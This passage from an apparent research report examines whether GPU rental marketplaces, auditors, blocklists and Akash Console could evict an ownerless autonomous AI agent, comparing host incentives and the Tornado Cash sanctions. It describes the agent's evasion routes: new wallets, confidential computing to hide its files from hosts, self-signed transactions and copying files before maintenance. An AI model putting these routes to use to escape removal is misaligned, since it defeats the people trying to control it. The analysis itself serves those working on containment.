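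How quickly a host can find a new tenant matters even more, but there is little public evidence on it. Vast.ai advertises more than 120,000 customers in *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, but that figure comes from marketing aimed at hosts, and each host competes with over 10,000 other listings. Vast.ai prioritizes data-centre GPUs such as the H100 for verification because demand for them is highest, so their owners can probably replace a tenant sooner than owners of older gaming cards.

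### When it pays to look

A host can inspect a container before deciding whether to evict it. Suppose the inspection takes an hour, which the host values at $50. If one tenant in 10,000 would cost the host $11,520, inspecting a tenant at random saves at most $1.15 on average. The inspection is worth $50 only if the chance of finding such a tenant is above about 0.4%, or one in 230.

A complaint can easily raise the chance that far. If four tenants share the machine and the host can't trace a complaint to any of them, each is 25% likely to be responsible. Inspecting all four costs $200, which is much cheaper than evicting the wrong one and losing the connection anyway. Without a complaint or an alert, a host has little financial reason to look, even if it would immediately evict an agent it found. If somebody built a moderation tool that many hosts could share, it could lower the cost of looking.

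### Vast.ai's end dates and reliability scores

Vast.ai tells hosts to plan for 100% uptime and to honour every rental until its end date. If one contract on a machine ends in March and another in June, the host has to keep the machine online until June.

However, the host chooses the end date before anyone rents. With week-long offers, it never risks more than $672 of the agent's rent, and it can drop the agent without penalty by letting the contract expire. But extending the end date extends the contract of every current tenant on the machine, so a host that wanted to keep three tenants and drop the fourth would have to let all four contracts lapse and hope the other three rented again. A host that forgets to set an end date leaves its offer open indefinitely.

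Evicting a tenant early can lower the machine's reliability score. The score falls when the machine loses its connection and also when a tenant's container won't start, so stopping only the agent's container may not avoid the penalty. Vast.ai penalizes machines with low average earnings less for going offline. Restarting during a rental lowers the score less if the host schedules maintenance first. Scheduling maintenance also sends tenants a notice to save their work, which would give an agent time to copy its files. This notice is the closest thing hosts have to an established way of messaging tenants.

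The cost of a lower score is hard to estimate. If it reduced the eight-GPU machine's income by 5% for a month, the host would lose $576, three times the rent it loses by waiting two days for a new tenant. The break-even probability would rise from 1.7% to 6.7%.

A larger problem is that stopping the container doesn't end the contract. The two GPUs would presumably stay assigned to the agent until the end date, so the host couldn't rent them out again before then. The host would usually do better to report the agent to Vast.ai, if it can find out whom to contact, and let the company end the rental.

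Vast.ai may also give hosts a reason to act. It removes a machine's verified status while the machine has an unresolved error, and it lists "detected abuse or policy violations" among the common causes. It is unclear whether this covers abuse by a tenant or only by the host. If it covers tenants, a host that keeps an abusive agent could lose its verified status, whereas a drop in reliability alone would not remove that status.

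### TensorDock's fivefold penalty

Under TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024), a host pays five times a server's hourly earnings if the server unexpectedly disconnects or reboots and stays down for between two minutes and an hour. For longer outages, the agreement's worked example multiplies this penalty by the number of hours, so a day's interruption of the agent's two GPUs would cost the host $480. If the host also loses the customer's data, TensorDock can charge up to the server's earnings for the previous month.

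If TensorDock charged the host for the two days it took to find a new tenant, the break-even probability would rise from 1.7% to 10%. The money goes to the customer as credit, so an agent whose host illegitimately switched it off for a day would receive $480, enough to run its eight GPUs for another 30 hours.

The rule may not apply to every eviction, because it refers to physical servers going down, and stopping only the agent's virtual machine leaves the server running. The agreement also doesn't count an interruption as downtime if a host's security policies identify malicious traffic and cut it off, so a host that automatically blocks password guessing pays nothing. This exception wouldn't help a host that evicted a well-behaved agent for having no owner.

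The agreement separately lets a host ask to end its contract "if and only if there is documented evidence of illegal activities", but the host must then give TensorDock 14 days of free access to move customers' data to another host. That access would be worth $1,344 for the agent's two GPUs, or $5,376 if the host had to provide all eight. As written, the clause ends the host's whole agreement with TensorDock rather than a single rental. Because it also provides for moving the tenant's data, the agent could continue on another machine unless TensorDock closed its account.

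Evidence is also hard to get. The host may not access a customer's data or rented machine without TensorDock's written consent, so until then it would have to rely on complaints and network traffic records. The sensible first step is to report the tenant to TensorDock, which has a 24-hour standard for responding to customers and hosts, although it may respond without removing the tenant.

These terms date from March 2024. As of November 2026, TensorDock's documentation still lists the hosting agreement among its public policies, so it appears to be in force, but the company can change the terms and the figures may now differ. Voltage Park, which bought TensorDock in 2025, said it would expand the marketplace's relationships with hosts. Thunder Compute (2026), a competitor, claims that TensorDock's own monitor recorded availability of about 6% in October 2025 and zero that November, and a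 partial recovery since. If that is right, the agreement may now affect few hosts, but it still shows how expensive a marketplace can make eviction.

### The 98% rule proposed for Akash

Akash has no comparable fine, but Akash Network's proposed verification system, AEP-86, would count evictions against hosts that want either of its two highest ratings. The chain would calculate

completion rate = (total leases − leases the host ended early) / total leases

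over a set period and require at least 98%. It would skip the check for hosts with fewer than 10 leases in that period.

A host with between 10 and 49 leases couldn't end any of them early. With 10 leases, one eviction lowers the rate to 90%, and with 49 it lowers it to just under 98%. A host with 50 leases can evict one tenant, and a host with 100 can evict two. Small hosts that want a high rating would therefore have the least room to evict, while a hobbyist who doesn't care about the rating could evict anyone.

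The proposal's formula makes no exception for abuse. An auditor who agreed that the host was right to evict an attacker couldn't overrule the calculation, because the chain would reject the rating. However, the chain checks the rate when an auditor submits a rating, and the two highest ratings last 90 days, so a host that had just renewed one of them wouldn't lose it immediately.

The rule is meant to protect tenants from hosts who drop them for a higher offer. But the formula counts only leases that the host closes early, so a host that deleted the agent's containers and left the lease open would probably keep its rate. Because closing the lease would damage the host's record, the rule could encourage hosts to evict in the way that is hardest for outsiders to see.

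A host with the highest rating would also risk losing part of its bond if it did this. To hold that rating, it would have to publish a service guarantee and post a bond that includes 200 AKT per GPU, or 1,600 AKT for eight GPUs. Token holders could vote to confiscate some of the bond if the host broke its guarantee.

### What moved an abuse-tolerant host to act

No GPU host appears to have published an account of how it weighs a tenant's rent against complaints. The closest evidence comes from a conventional hosting company in the Netherlands with a reputation for tolerating abuse. Dutch investigators copied its records in a 2020 raid. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) matched 1.3 million abuse reports from nine years of those records with the warnings the company sent to its customers.

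The company sent a warning for 2.6% of the reports, or 9.7% excluding copyright complaints. In the category that includes password guessing, malware and phishing, 8.6% of reports led to a warning, with a median delay of about 68 hours. A customer might ignore a warning. The researchers identified four customers whom the company removed for abuse, all for attacks that flood a target with traffic. Such attacks also disrupted the company's own network.

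The company paid much more attention to complaints from organizations that could hurt its business. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, can extend a listing from one address to a company's entire network. The company passed on 60% of Spamhaus's reports about spam, but it rarely acted on automatic reports from victims of password guessing. In 2011 the company admitted to a customer that it "didn't care" about the first listings. It changed its mind after Spamhaus listed all its addresses and thousands of people couldn't send email. In the calculation, this raised L from the value of one customer to the value of nearly all of them.

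The company kept some of its worst customers. The customer with the most reports in the category that includes password guessing had over 18,000 and had been with the company for years, but the company never removed it. The company took another customer's servers offline and told it to leave, but resumed business with it after negotiation. Both customers were resellers, who rent servers to rent them out again, so they may have been valuable to the company. Bijmans and colleagues couldn't test whether the company was more lenient with customers who paid more, because the authorities had removed billing details from the data.

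Bijmans and colleagues are reluctant to generalize from one notorious company, which is a poor guide to the average host. They cite earlier studies in which a substantial share of hosting companies removed abusive material after a warning. But the case is informative about hosts with little interest in preventing abuse. Such a host might ignore the small company whose server the agent attacked, yet respond quickly to its own internet provider.

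The provider's sanction also has to be large enough to motivate the host. RAKsmart, a hosting company, charges customers $30 for each IP address reported for port scanning, spam and similar abuse. A host that paid this every day would still keep $66 of the agent's $96 daily rent. At Advin Servers, suspension for an unanswered complaint would cost a host with eight busy GPUs $384 a day, which gives the host a much better reason to investigate.

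### Evicting a harmless agent on principle

If the agent pays on time and harms nobody, p is close to zero and no plausible value of L makes eviction profitable. A host would need some other reason to evict, such as a personal objection to ownerless agents. Evicting for such a reason would be fairly cheap on Akash if the host hadn't agreed to a notice period. The host would lose $192 if it found a new tenant in two days, and at most $1,250 if the agent never added to its deposit.

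A hosting company, unlike an anonymous hobbyist, has a brand to protect, so it might also evict a harmless agent if it expected its business customers to object. But a company that sells reliability could damage its reputation more by removing a paying customer who had broken no rule.

Such objections would have to be common among hosts to remove the agent completely. If each host independently had a 10% chance of evicting a harmless, paying agent on principle, at least one of the example tenant's four hosts would evict it about 34% of the time, but all four would evict it in only one case in 10,000.

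## Provider audits and lists of permitted tenants

If hosts rarely agree to evict a paying tenant, someone who deals with many hosts at once might get more workloads removed. Akash's auditors examine hosts for the benefit of tenants, and no equivalent auditor examines tenants. Separate lists do screen tenants, but most can only keep a tenant out, not remove one that is already running.

### How tenants choose audited hosts

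Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* (2020), also known as AEP-9, says that bad actors are hard to filter out because anyone with a valid key can rent from any host, but it addresses only bad actors who are hosts. Under AEP-9, which Akash completed in February 2021, an auditor publishes a signed list of hosts and their properties (called "audited attributes") on the blockchain. A tenant can name an auditor's address in the "signedBy" field of its deployment file, and the chain then accepts bids only from hosts that this auditor has signed.

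According to Akash Network's *How does Security work on Akash?*, anyone can act as an auditor by sending a transaction that assigns attributes to a host, so a signature is worth only as much as the signer's reputation. An early answer in the forum thread *Provider* called the attributes "arbitrary" and said that Akash signed only the hosts it ran itself. According to an older Akash Network guide, independent hosts could later ask a community member called Andy on Discord to vet them, and they then received a signature from Akash's own address.

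Akash authenticates tenants in a narrow sense. Each account issues itself a certificate, valid for a year by default, which the host uses to check that whoever connects to a deployment controls the account that owns it. Because accounts issue their own certificates, an ownerless agent can get one as easily as any other tenant.

### What the current audit tests

To pass Akash Network's current audit, a host has to publish the name of its organization, a working email address, a website, a Discord username, its location, the facility that houses the machines and its internet provider. It also needs 64 processor cores, 128 GiB of memory, and upload and download speeds of at least 500 Mbps. The audit sets no minimum number of GPUs. Owners of smaller GPU machines are supposed to join a separate programme called Homenode.

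The host then runs a benchmark, which often takes about an hour, and posts the results in a public request on GitHub. A reviewer compares them with the host's published attributes and checks that the host is in the Akash Discord.

None of these requirements concerns the host's tenants. A host can pass without setting rules about what tenants may run, keeping records of their connections or explaining how it handles complaints. A victim who has already worked out which host an attack came from might still use the audit to find a working email address for the host, and the name of the internet provider to contact if the host doesn't reply.

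The audit procedure also shows that a wallet address reveals little about who controls it. To run the benchmark, the host must rent its own machine, but Akash doesn't allow the same account to be both host and tenant on one lease. The host therefore creates a second wallet, funds it and uses it to accept its own bid. The blockchain shows different addresses for the host and tenant, although one person controls both.

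### The five tiers of AEP-86

Akash Network criticizes its current audit for being all-or-nothing and depending on a few human reviewers. AEP-86, the proposal discussed earlier, would replace the audit with five tiers. The table shows the proposal's initial settings.

| Tier | Main addition to the tier below | Minimum time since registration | Bond per GPU | How long a rating lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
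| Level 4 (Permissionless) | None; the host has only registered | None | None | No rating to expire |
| Level 3 (Identified) | Known operator and officially signed software | None | None | 365 days |
| Level 2 (Verified) | Tests of hardware, network and location | 30 days | 50 AKT | 180 days |
| Level 1 (Established) | 99% availability over 90 days, and tests under load | 120 days | 100 AKT | 90 days |
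| Level 0 (Trusted) | Outside inspection of the data centre | 300 days | 200 AKT | 90 days |

Only auditors approved by token holders could rate hosts. An auditor would submit an attestation containing the host's tier, any special capabilities the auditor had confirmed and a digital fingerprint of the evidence. The evidence itself would stay off the chain. The chain would reject the attestation if the host had registered too recently, posted too small a bond or failed another test that the chain can perform by itself. If two auditors' ratings of the same host differed by more than one tier, the chain would cancel both ratings and freeze both auditors' bonds until token holders settled the dispute or 90 days had passed.

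A Level 0 host would have to show a business registration, while its tenant would still need only a key and money.

One of the tests does protect against bad tenants. At Level 1, auditors would check that a tenant can't reach the files, programs or network of other tenants on the same host. This isolation would limit the damage an abusive agent could do to them, but wouldn't identify the agent or protect anyone outside the machine.

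Another part of AEP-86 could make tenants harder to inspect. Auditors could confirm that a host offers confidential computing, and a tenant could then accept bids only from hosts with that confirmation. Most tenants who did this would probably be businesses with sensitive data, but an agent could also do it to keep its host from reading its files.

### Whether AEP-86 is active

AEP-86 does not appear to be in force. Akash Network's *github akash-network/node v2.1.0-alpha.aep86.0* (2026), a test release of the blockchain software from 4 June, includes the tiers and the filter that would reject bids from hosts rated too low. But in its audit instructions for hosts, Akash Network describes the older audit as the only way to get an official audited badge.

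The tiers would have no effect when the code first reaches the live network. In the first of the plan's four phases, the old and new systems run side by side, and the setting that controls whether the chain enforces the tiers starts as "false". Token holders would have to vote to change it, which Akash Network expects three to six months after the first phase begins. Until then, a tenant could ask for a Level 2 host and the chain would accept the order, but it would also accept bids from hosts with no rating.

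### Losing an attestation doesn't end a lease

Under AEP-86, a host could lose a rating in several ways:

- the rating expires and nobody renews it
- the auditor revokes it, which takes effect immediately
- the host removes it
- token holders vote to cancel it
- the host's bond falls below the minimum for that tier

A host that stopped posting daily summaries of its hardware would also lose the benefit of any rating at Level 2 or above until it posted a new summary.

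None of this would affect running containers. The chain would check a host's rating when the host bids on an order, and AEP-86 has no rule for closing a lease if the host later loses that rating. The same is true of today's audited attributes, because AEP-9 also filters only bids. Suppose the example tenant asked for a Level 2 host and an auditor revoked its host's rating on the third day. The host couldn't bid on new Level 2 orders, but the agent's two GPUs would keep running and the host would keep earning $96 a day.

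Losing the rating could even make the host less willing to evict the agent. Customers who insist on a rating would go elsewhere, so the host might need longer to find a new tenant for those two GPUs, which would raise R in the earlier calculation.

AEP-86 allows auditors to revoke their own attestations at any time, so an auditor could threaten to revoke the rating of any host that knowingly kept an ownerless agent. But the auditor would first have to learn about the tenant, and the daily summaries wouldn't help, since they give the number of leases and the hardware in use but not what the tenants run.

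The threat would also be weak against a host with two auditors, because the chain uses a host's best valid rating. If one auditor withdrew a Level 1 rating and another's remained, the host could still bid on any order that required Level 1, unless the tenant had asked for the first auditor. If a tenant names two auditors, one passage of AEP-86 says the host needs ratings from both, but its rule for filtering bids accepts either. A host that gave in and closed the lease early would also lower its lease completion rate, which counts against it at the next audit.

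### Lists of wallet addresses

Akash hosts have their own tool for screening tenants, a script that their software runs to calculate a price when an order arrives. Hosts can write their own version. Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service* shows that the script is an ordinary setting, so a host shouldn't have to modify the signed software to use it and risk its rating under AEP-86. According to an older Akash Network installation guide, the script has five seconds to return a price, and hosts can also use it to admit only listed wallet addresses.

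Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024), or AEP-44, describes how a host can keep an allowlist of wallets and have its software bid only on their orders. Hosts use the list to reserve machines for customers who have booked them. AEP-44 notes that the list applies to everything the host offers, so a host with eight GPUs can't keep six for known customers and leave two open to strangers. It also notes that the list takes manual work, because the customer has to contact the host directly and give it a wallet address.

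AEP-44 would let hosts apply the allowlist to individual machines and update it automatically when a customer pays for a reservation. The proposal had a target date of 31 October 2026 and was still a draft in July. It would make allowlists more convenient, but fewer hosts might exclude unlisted customers entirely, since a host could reserve one machine and leave the rest open.

Hosts can use the same script for a denylist, which refuses orders from listed wallets and accepts the rest. Anyone can create a wallet address for free and without permission. A new address isn't on any list, so a denylist admits it and an allowlist refuses it. A host can't treat new addresses as suspicious, because every first-time customer has one.

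IPFS's *Content Blocking in Kubo*, documentation for software that shares files between computers, makes the same point about blocking files. It compares maintaining a denylist to whack-a-mole and recommends an allowlist for operators who need to serve only a known set of files.

A denylist can still be of some use against an agent. A capable agent might change wallets, but a mediocre one whose creator had disappeared might keep using its original wallet, and a single entry would keep it off that host indefinitely. Transfers between wallets are also public, so someone who cared enough could try to follow the money to a new address.

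Some companies sell this kind of tracing. TRM Labs says in *Akash (AKT)* that its screening service scores Akash addresses against sanctioned parties and others it has linked to high-risk activity. This is a marketing page, so it is weak evidence of how many addresses the company can identify. The service also looks for known wrongdoers, so it would have nothing to find on an ownerless agent that had never harmed anyone.

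### What an allowlist costs a host

An allowlist is the strongest control an individual Akash host has over who rents from it, but it is expensive because it also excludes legitimate customers. Suppose 100 orders that a host could fill arrive in a month, and only ten come from wallets on its list. The host gives up the other 90, all or nearly all of them from legitimate customers. It also loses the marketplace's main convenience, which is being able to rent GPUs to strangers unattended.

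Hosts can reduce their work by letting somebody else maintain the list. A commenter on *Praetor Funding Proposal #92* suggested in 2023 that hosts could rely on an organization that admits only people who have completed an identity check. A host might also accept only students whose university vouches for them. Either arrangement would let hosts accept customers they have never dealt with, as long as those customers are willing to identify themselves.

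This kind of identity check, if done properly, would stop an agent that had no owner when it arrived. Like a marketplace's sign-up check, it would miss an agent that lost its owner later. A listed customer could also hand control of its wallet to an agent without telling the host.

The same commenter also asked for allowlists of container images. These are harder to build on Akash because the host doesn't see the image name until after the lease begins. The commenter proposed that tenants label their orders as using an approved image, and that some hosts bid only on orders with that label. But tenants would apply the label themselves, so the host would still have to check the manifest when it arrived and close the lease if the label was false. An agent running on a stock model server would pass even if the host checked properly, since that image would probably be among the first approved.

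Adding a tenant to a wallet denylist, or removing it from an allowlist, does not evict it. The script runs when an order arrives, so the change affects only the host's future bids. To evict the tenant immediately, the host also has to close the lease.

### A shared database of unwanted applications

*Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024), a one-paragraph proposal also known as AEP-38, proposes tools that would let Akash hosts keep out applications that break their policies. The main component is a database of known offensive applications, organized by region, which the Akash community would compile and each host could adapt. Murty's stated reason is that hosts need to protect their company or brand.

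AEP-38 has a target date of 31 December 2026. It was still a draft in July 2026, a year after its last update, and there is no sign that hosts can use the tools yet. Praetor's developers promised a similar feature for mid-2023, so the target date may be unreliable.

A shared database would make screening less work for each host and let hosts act on each other's discoveries. If one of the example tenant's four hosts identified the agent's software and the community listed it, the other three could act without having detected it themselves.

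The draft doesn't say whether a new entry would end existing leases or only prevent new ones, which is the most important question for eviction. To identify an application by its image, the hosts' software would have to wait for the manifest, so it would need to be able to close a lease that had just begun. Its developers could probably extend this ability to older leases without much difficulty, but they could also decide not to, to protect customers from a mistaken entry.

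Mistakes in the database would be serious because they would affect every host that used it. Murty would let hosts modify the list, so a host that noticed a bad entry could overrule it. The database would also work best for software with a recognizable name, such as the two bandwidth-selling services that hosts were blocking in 2023. "Offensive application" doesn't describe an ownerless agent well, because the agent may be running the same model server and agent code as hundreds of legitimate customers, and listing either would block all of them.

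### Golem's limits on internet access

Hosts on Golem, another network where people rent out their computers, can restrict what a tenant's program may connect to, whoever the tenant is. According to Golem Network's *Outbound Networking*, a host can allow connections to any address, to listed addresses or to none. The default is a list maintained by Golem Factory, the company behind the network, and consists mostly of software download sites and services for reaching blockchains.

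On Golem Network, internet access is checked before the work starts. According to Golem's instructions for tenants, a tenant that wants internet access must list in its manifest the addresses its program will contact, and the host must offer access to those addresses. On Akash, by contrast, the manifest arrives after the host has committed to the lease.

A host can also set different rules for different tenants. Golem Network's *Accessing the Internet from Golem providers* distinguishes three groups: everyone, tenants whose program is signed by somebody the host trusts, and tenants who hold a certificate from somebody the host trusts. Golem Factory calls one form of this certificate system its first "KYC solution", after the "know your customer" checks that banks perform. But a tenant can also create its own certificate, which Golem Network recommends posting in a Discord channel with a request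 for hosts to trust it.

Hosts then have to judge the request for themselves, and Golem Network expects each one to weigh the extra earnings against the security risk. An agent could write a plausible request, so the certificate system excludes ownerless agents only if hosts ask who is behind a certificate before they accept it.

Golem's default list would probably have worked better than any complaint against the agent in the earlier example that guesses passwords on a small company's server. The server wouldn't be on the list, so the attack would fail at the first attempt without anyone having to notice it. But an agent that only needed to compute, download software and send payments might run for weeks within the list. Golem's system is therefore good at preventing some kinds of harm but does little to exclude agents.

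Hosts may also switch the protection off. Golem warns that unrestricted access carries the same risk as running an exit node on Tor, an anonymity network whose exit nodes send strangers' traffic out under their own addresses. But it also tells hosts that they may get more work if they allow all traffic and less if they block it all.

Removing an address from the list probably affects only later tasks, because Golem compares the manifest with the host's rules before the work begins, but it is unclear whether the change also cuts off programs that are already running. To stop a running program, a host would have to end the task.

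### Flux's central blocklist

Flux, a network whose hosts run customers' containers, comes closest to having a central power to evict workloads. Its developers maintain a single list of blocked software, which every host's machine downloads automatically. Since a release in November 2025, Flux's software has checked each application's image, identifying code and owner's identity against the list. Each machine checks its applications every hour but downloads a new copy of the list only every six hours, so a new entry should take effect on every connected machine within about seven hours. Before that release, machines downloaded the list every hour. The change reduced network traffic but slowed the response to new entries.

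It is not completely certain that a new entry on the central list stops containers that are already running. In the notes for the November release, Flux mentions only that blocked applications are less likely to start. But an hourly check would make little sense if it ignored running applications. In the notes for an earlier release, Flux told hosts that a running application could take up to an hour to disappear after they blocked it on their own machine. The central list very likely works the same way.

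That earlier release let each host block up to ten images or publishers, except for applications in Flux's own marketplace. By July 2026, Flux had announced that it would remove this option because hosts had misused it. Hosts would instead report suspicious applications and request investigations through a central portal. They would be able to see the names and deployment history of applications on the network, but no private data.

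This change would let Flux, rather than each host, decide what to block. A host that objected to ownerless agents on principle could no longer block one through the software and would have to convince Flux to block it everywhere. The host could still delete the container by hand, but this has been riskier since April 2026, when Flux's software began recording signs of tampering, such as containers that vanish. The software penalizes a host that has more than ten such events and also appears on a central list of offenders. Akash keeps no comparable record of hosts that delete containers.

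The table compares the controls, with delays counted from the moment somebody changes the list.

| Control | Who decides | What the list contains | Effect on running containers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash wallet list | Each host | Tenants' addresses | None | Applies to the host's next bid (fixed by the software) |
| AEP-38 database (draft) | The community, with changes by each host | Applications | Undecided | Unknown |
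| Golem outbound rules | Each host, with a default list from Golem Factory | Internet addresses | Probably none | Probably the next task (estimated) |
| Flux blocklist | Flux | Images, applications and owners | Very probably stops them | Up to about 7 hours (fixed by the software) |

If the example tenant ran its four copies on Flux under one owner, a single entry could remove all of them the same day. Flux would still have to learn about the agent, and its notes give no figure for how long it takes to act on a report.

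It would also have to choose what to block. Blocking the image would be the hardest for the agent to get around, but if the image were a popular model server, every other customer using it would lose their containers too. Blocking the owner would affect only the agent, but as an ordinary denylist entry, it would not stop the same software from running under a new owner's name.

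## What blocking a tenant at the web front-end achieves

Flux can stop a program on every host because all the machines download the same blocklist. Akash has no such list, but many tenants reach it through one website, Akash Console, whose operator could block an agent. The effect depends on who holds the key to the tenant's wallet. A tenant that holds its own key loses only the convenience of the website. If Console holds the key, the operator can probably end all of the tenant's leases within a minute, including any with a 30-day reclamation window.

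### Four routes to the same hosts

| Route | Who holds the wallet's key | How the tenant pays | What the route depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console website | Console | Card, coupon or trial credit | An account and the operator's servers |
| Console API | Console | Card, coupon or trial credit | An API key and the operator's servers |
| Console Air | The tenant | Cryptocurrency | A copy of the software and a blockchain node |
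| Command line or developer tools | The tenant | Cryptocurrency | A blockchain node |

The Console API lets software do what a person does on the website. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the account. According to Akash Network's *Getting Started*, Console signs the blockchain transactions and sends the manifest to the host. If Console rejects the key, the program gets an error message and nothing reaches the blockchain.

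On the other two routes, the tenant signs its own transactions and sends them to a node, one of the computers that keep a copy of the blockchain and pass on new transactions. Akash Network's developer reference, *Akash SDK*, uses public nodes in its examples, but the tenant can change the node's address. If one node's operator refuses a tenant, the tenant can try another node or run its own. Akash Network's *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2026) sets out a 24-month move to the Solana blockchain, after which these routes will rely on Solana's nodes.

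### Tenants with their own wallets

Until 18 May 2026, tenants who sign their own transactions could connect their wallets to Akash's Console website. To simplify Console, Akash then moved that feature to Console Air, an open-source program that anyone can run. According to Akash Network's *Console Split*, card users accounted for over 85% of spending through Console, and developers had to build almost every feature twice.

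After the split, tenants with their own wallets could no longer update or close their deployments on the website. In *Introducing Console Air*, Beauchamp calls the split "a UI change, not a chain change" and says it leaves leases, hosts and escrow unaffected. Blocking a single wallet on the old website would not have affected that wallet's containers either.

According to Akash Network's *Using Console with Your Wallet*, written before the split, the website offered these tenants a visual editor, more than 290 ready-made templates and a page for reading logs. An agent that can write its own deployment file needs none of these. Console Air gets information about hosts and prices from a data service it shares with the main website, so the operator could make Console Air less useful. But the operator couldn't stop a tenant from reading orders and bids on the blockchain.

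Nobody appears to have published how many of these tenants moved to Console Air, switched to other tools or left Akash. Those figures would be the best available evidence of how much Akash's tenants depend on its website.

### Tenants whose wallet Console manages

A managed tenant signs in with an email address or a social-media account and pays in dollars. Console holds the private key to the tenant's wallet, and the tenant can't export it. The tenant also can't link an existing wallet, so the example tenant couldn't spend its cryptocurrency this way. A more likely managed tenant is an agent whose creator opened the account, saved a card and then disappeared.

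Console's operator can probably close such a tenant's leases. A tenant can set a time limit for a deployment, and Akash Network's *How Funding Works* explains that Console closes the deployment when the limit is reached. Console's systems can therefore already sign a closing transaction without the tenant being present. It is a fairly safe inference that the operator could do the same to enforce a policy.

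On the blockchain, Console closes the lease as the tenant, not as the host. Reclamation windows bind only hosts, so Console's operator could end a lease with a 30-day window in about six seconds. It also wouldn't need the four hosts' agreement. A managed tenant on Akash is therefore in much the same position as an account holder on Vast.ai.

The operator also has information that hosts lack when they bid. Console records the deployment file when it creates the order and later uses the file to build the manifest. The operator could check the image name before any host commits to a lease, and search for the same image across all its managed tenants. But the file wouldn't show whether anyone was responsible for the agent.

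The table assumes that the example tenant's $5,000 is Console credit and that no card is available to add more.

| Action by the operator | What happens to the containers | Time until they stop | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the login and revoke the API keys | Console keeps paying the hosts from the balance | About 13 days | Calculated from the balance |
| Stop adding money to escrow | They run on the escrow they already have | About 2 days | Console's funding rule |
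| Close the deployments | The leases end and the hosts' software deletes the containers | Under a minute | Estimated |

Blocking the login is a slow way to stop a workload because Console funds running deployments automatically, and according to Akash Network's *API Reference*, tenants can't turn this off. Console keeps about two days' costs in escrow, or $768 for the example tenant, and the rest of the tenant's money stays in the account. If the creator had saved a card and switched on automatic payments, the agent could run for much longer than 13 days, until the bank or card company stopped the charges. API keys expire after a year at most, but an expired key only prevents the agent from managing its deployments and doesn't stop the containers.

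Console seems to require little proof of identity at sign-up. A card adds whatever checks the bank made on its holder, but new users can now get trial credit without one. The older guide describes a 30-day trial worth $100 that required a card and limited each deployment to 24 hours. It is unclear whether the amount and the time limit still apply. At the example tenant's rates, $100 would pay for all eight GPUs for a little over six hours.

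The rules for managed tenants are harder to establish. Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* for Homenode (2026) incorporate Console's terms, which suggests that Overclock Labs, the company that built Akash, also runs Console. The Homenode terms apply to people who supply GPUs from home, so they are only indirect evidence of how the company treats tenants. They set a minimum age, exclude people under US sanctions and allow the company to suspend accounts that break its rules. It is unclear whether Console promises tenants any notice before suspending them.

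Console's operator also has a commercial reason not to exclude agents as a group. Akash Network refers to an "agent-driven marketplace" and lists automated funding for agents as one use of escrow accounts that several people can pay into.

### Tornado Cash after the 2022 sanctions

The best-measured case of a protocol that lost its front-end is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury added it to a sanctions list. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (2023) explains that this effectively made it illegal for US citizens to use the program. The website went down, infrastructure companies blocked access, and within days the authorities arrested a developer in Amsterdam. The program remained on the blockchain, where anyone could still use it.

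Estimates of the fall in use range from 68% to 97%, partly because they measure different things over different periods. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the money flowing in fell by 68% in the first 30 days, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Swiss National Bank research reported by Fintech News Switzerland found that average weekly deposits fell by 74%, from 1,184 to about 307. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* compares the whole period before the sanctions with the sanctions period, and reports that daily transactions fell by 97% on Tornado Classic and 91% on Tornado Nova, two versions of the program.

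These figures probably overstate what blocking a website achieves on its own. People lost the website at the same time as they learned that using the program could be a crime, and the figures don't separate the two effects. Cambridge also finds that transactions across all Ethereum privacy protocols fell by 48%, which it attributes to legal uncertainty.

Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, after Tornado Cash was sanctioned, 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million into it, an average of nearly $129,000 each, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Only 75 of those addresses had deposited before the sanctions. The other 412 could have belonged to new users or to earlier users with new addresses.

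The sanctions also did not reliably remove the most harmful users. Cambridge cites an estimate that about 70% of the earlier volume was legitimate, and a later study which found that attackers kept using the program. People hiding stolen money have more reason to put up with inconvenience than people who only want privacy, and less reason to worry about breaking another law.

Use has recovered somewhat since. *Regulating decentralized systems* (2024) finds a lasting fall in transactions and in the diversity of users, but net flows returned to or exceeded their earlier level in most of the program's pools. Net flow is deposits minus withdrawals, so it can recover even if far fewer people use the program. Axios reported in *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) that usage was rising by August 2024. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and *The Impact of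 Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) finds a partial recovery afterwards.

By contrast, Hydra, an illegal online market that ran on its own servers, saw its cryptocurrency income fall to zero after German police seized them, according to FXStreet's *Sanctions couldn't pull the plug on Tornado Cash* (2023). A managed Console account is similar because it can't work without the operator's servers. A tenant with its own wallet is closer to a Tornado Cash user.

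### Whether an agent would give up as people did

Many people use a protocol's website because the alternatives are awkward. In *Console API for Credit Card Users*, Murty describes Akash's older developer tools as practically unusable for people without cryptocurrency expertise. Those tools are much less of an obstacle for an agent that writes code and has read the public documentation. The large falls at Tornado Cash are therefore a poor guide to how many capable agents would leave Akash if they lost access to the website.

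The legal threat would also work differently, since an ownerless agent has no responsible person to fine or arrest. A model trained to obey the law might stop once it learned of a ban, but a host couldn't count on that.

A less capable agent could be more dependent on a front-end than a person is. If its creator built it to rent GPUs only through the Console API, revoking its key might leave it unable to rent anything, even with credit in the account. A person would look for another tool, but the agent could do so only if it could change how it worked. Even then, it couldn't take the managed wallet's money with it.

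The legal threat might have more effect on Akash's hosts. Every Akash lease needs a willing host, whereas nobody has to run a machine for a particular Tornado Cash user. If renting to an ownerless agent became illegal, many hosts might want to refuse even if the law didn't deter the agent, but they would still have to recognize that the tenant was one.

Some of the people who add transactions to a blockchain may also refuse to process certain ones. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other Ethereum miner, stopped handling them after the sanctions. Deposits to Tornado Cash continued because other miners still accepted them.

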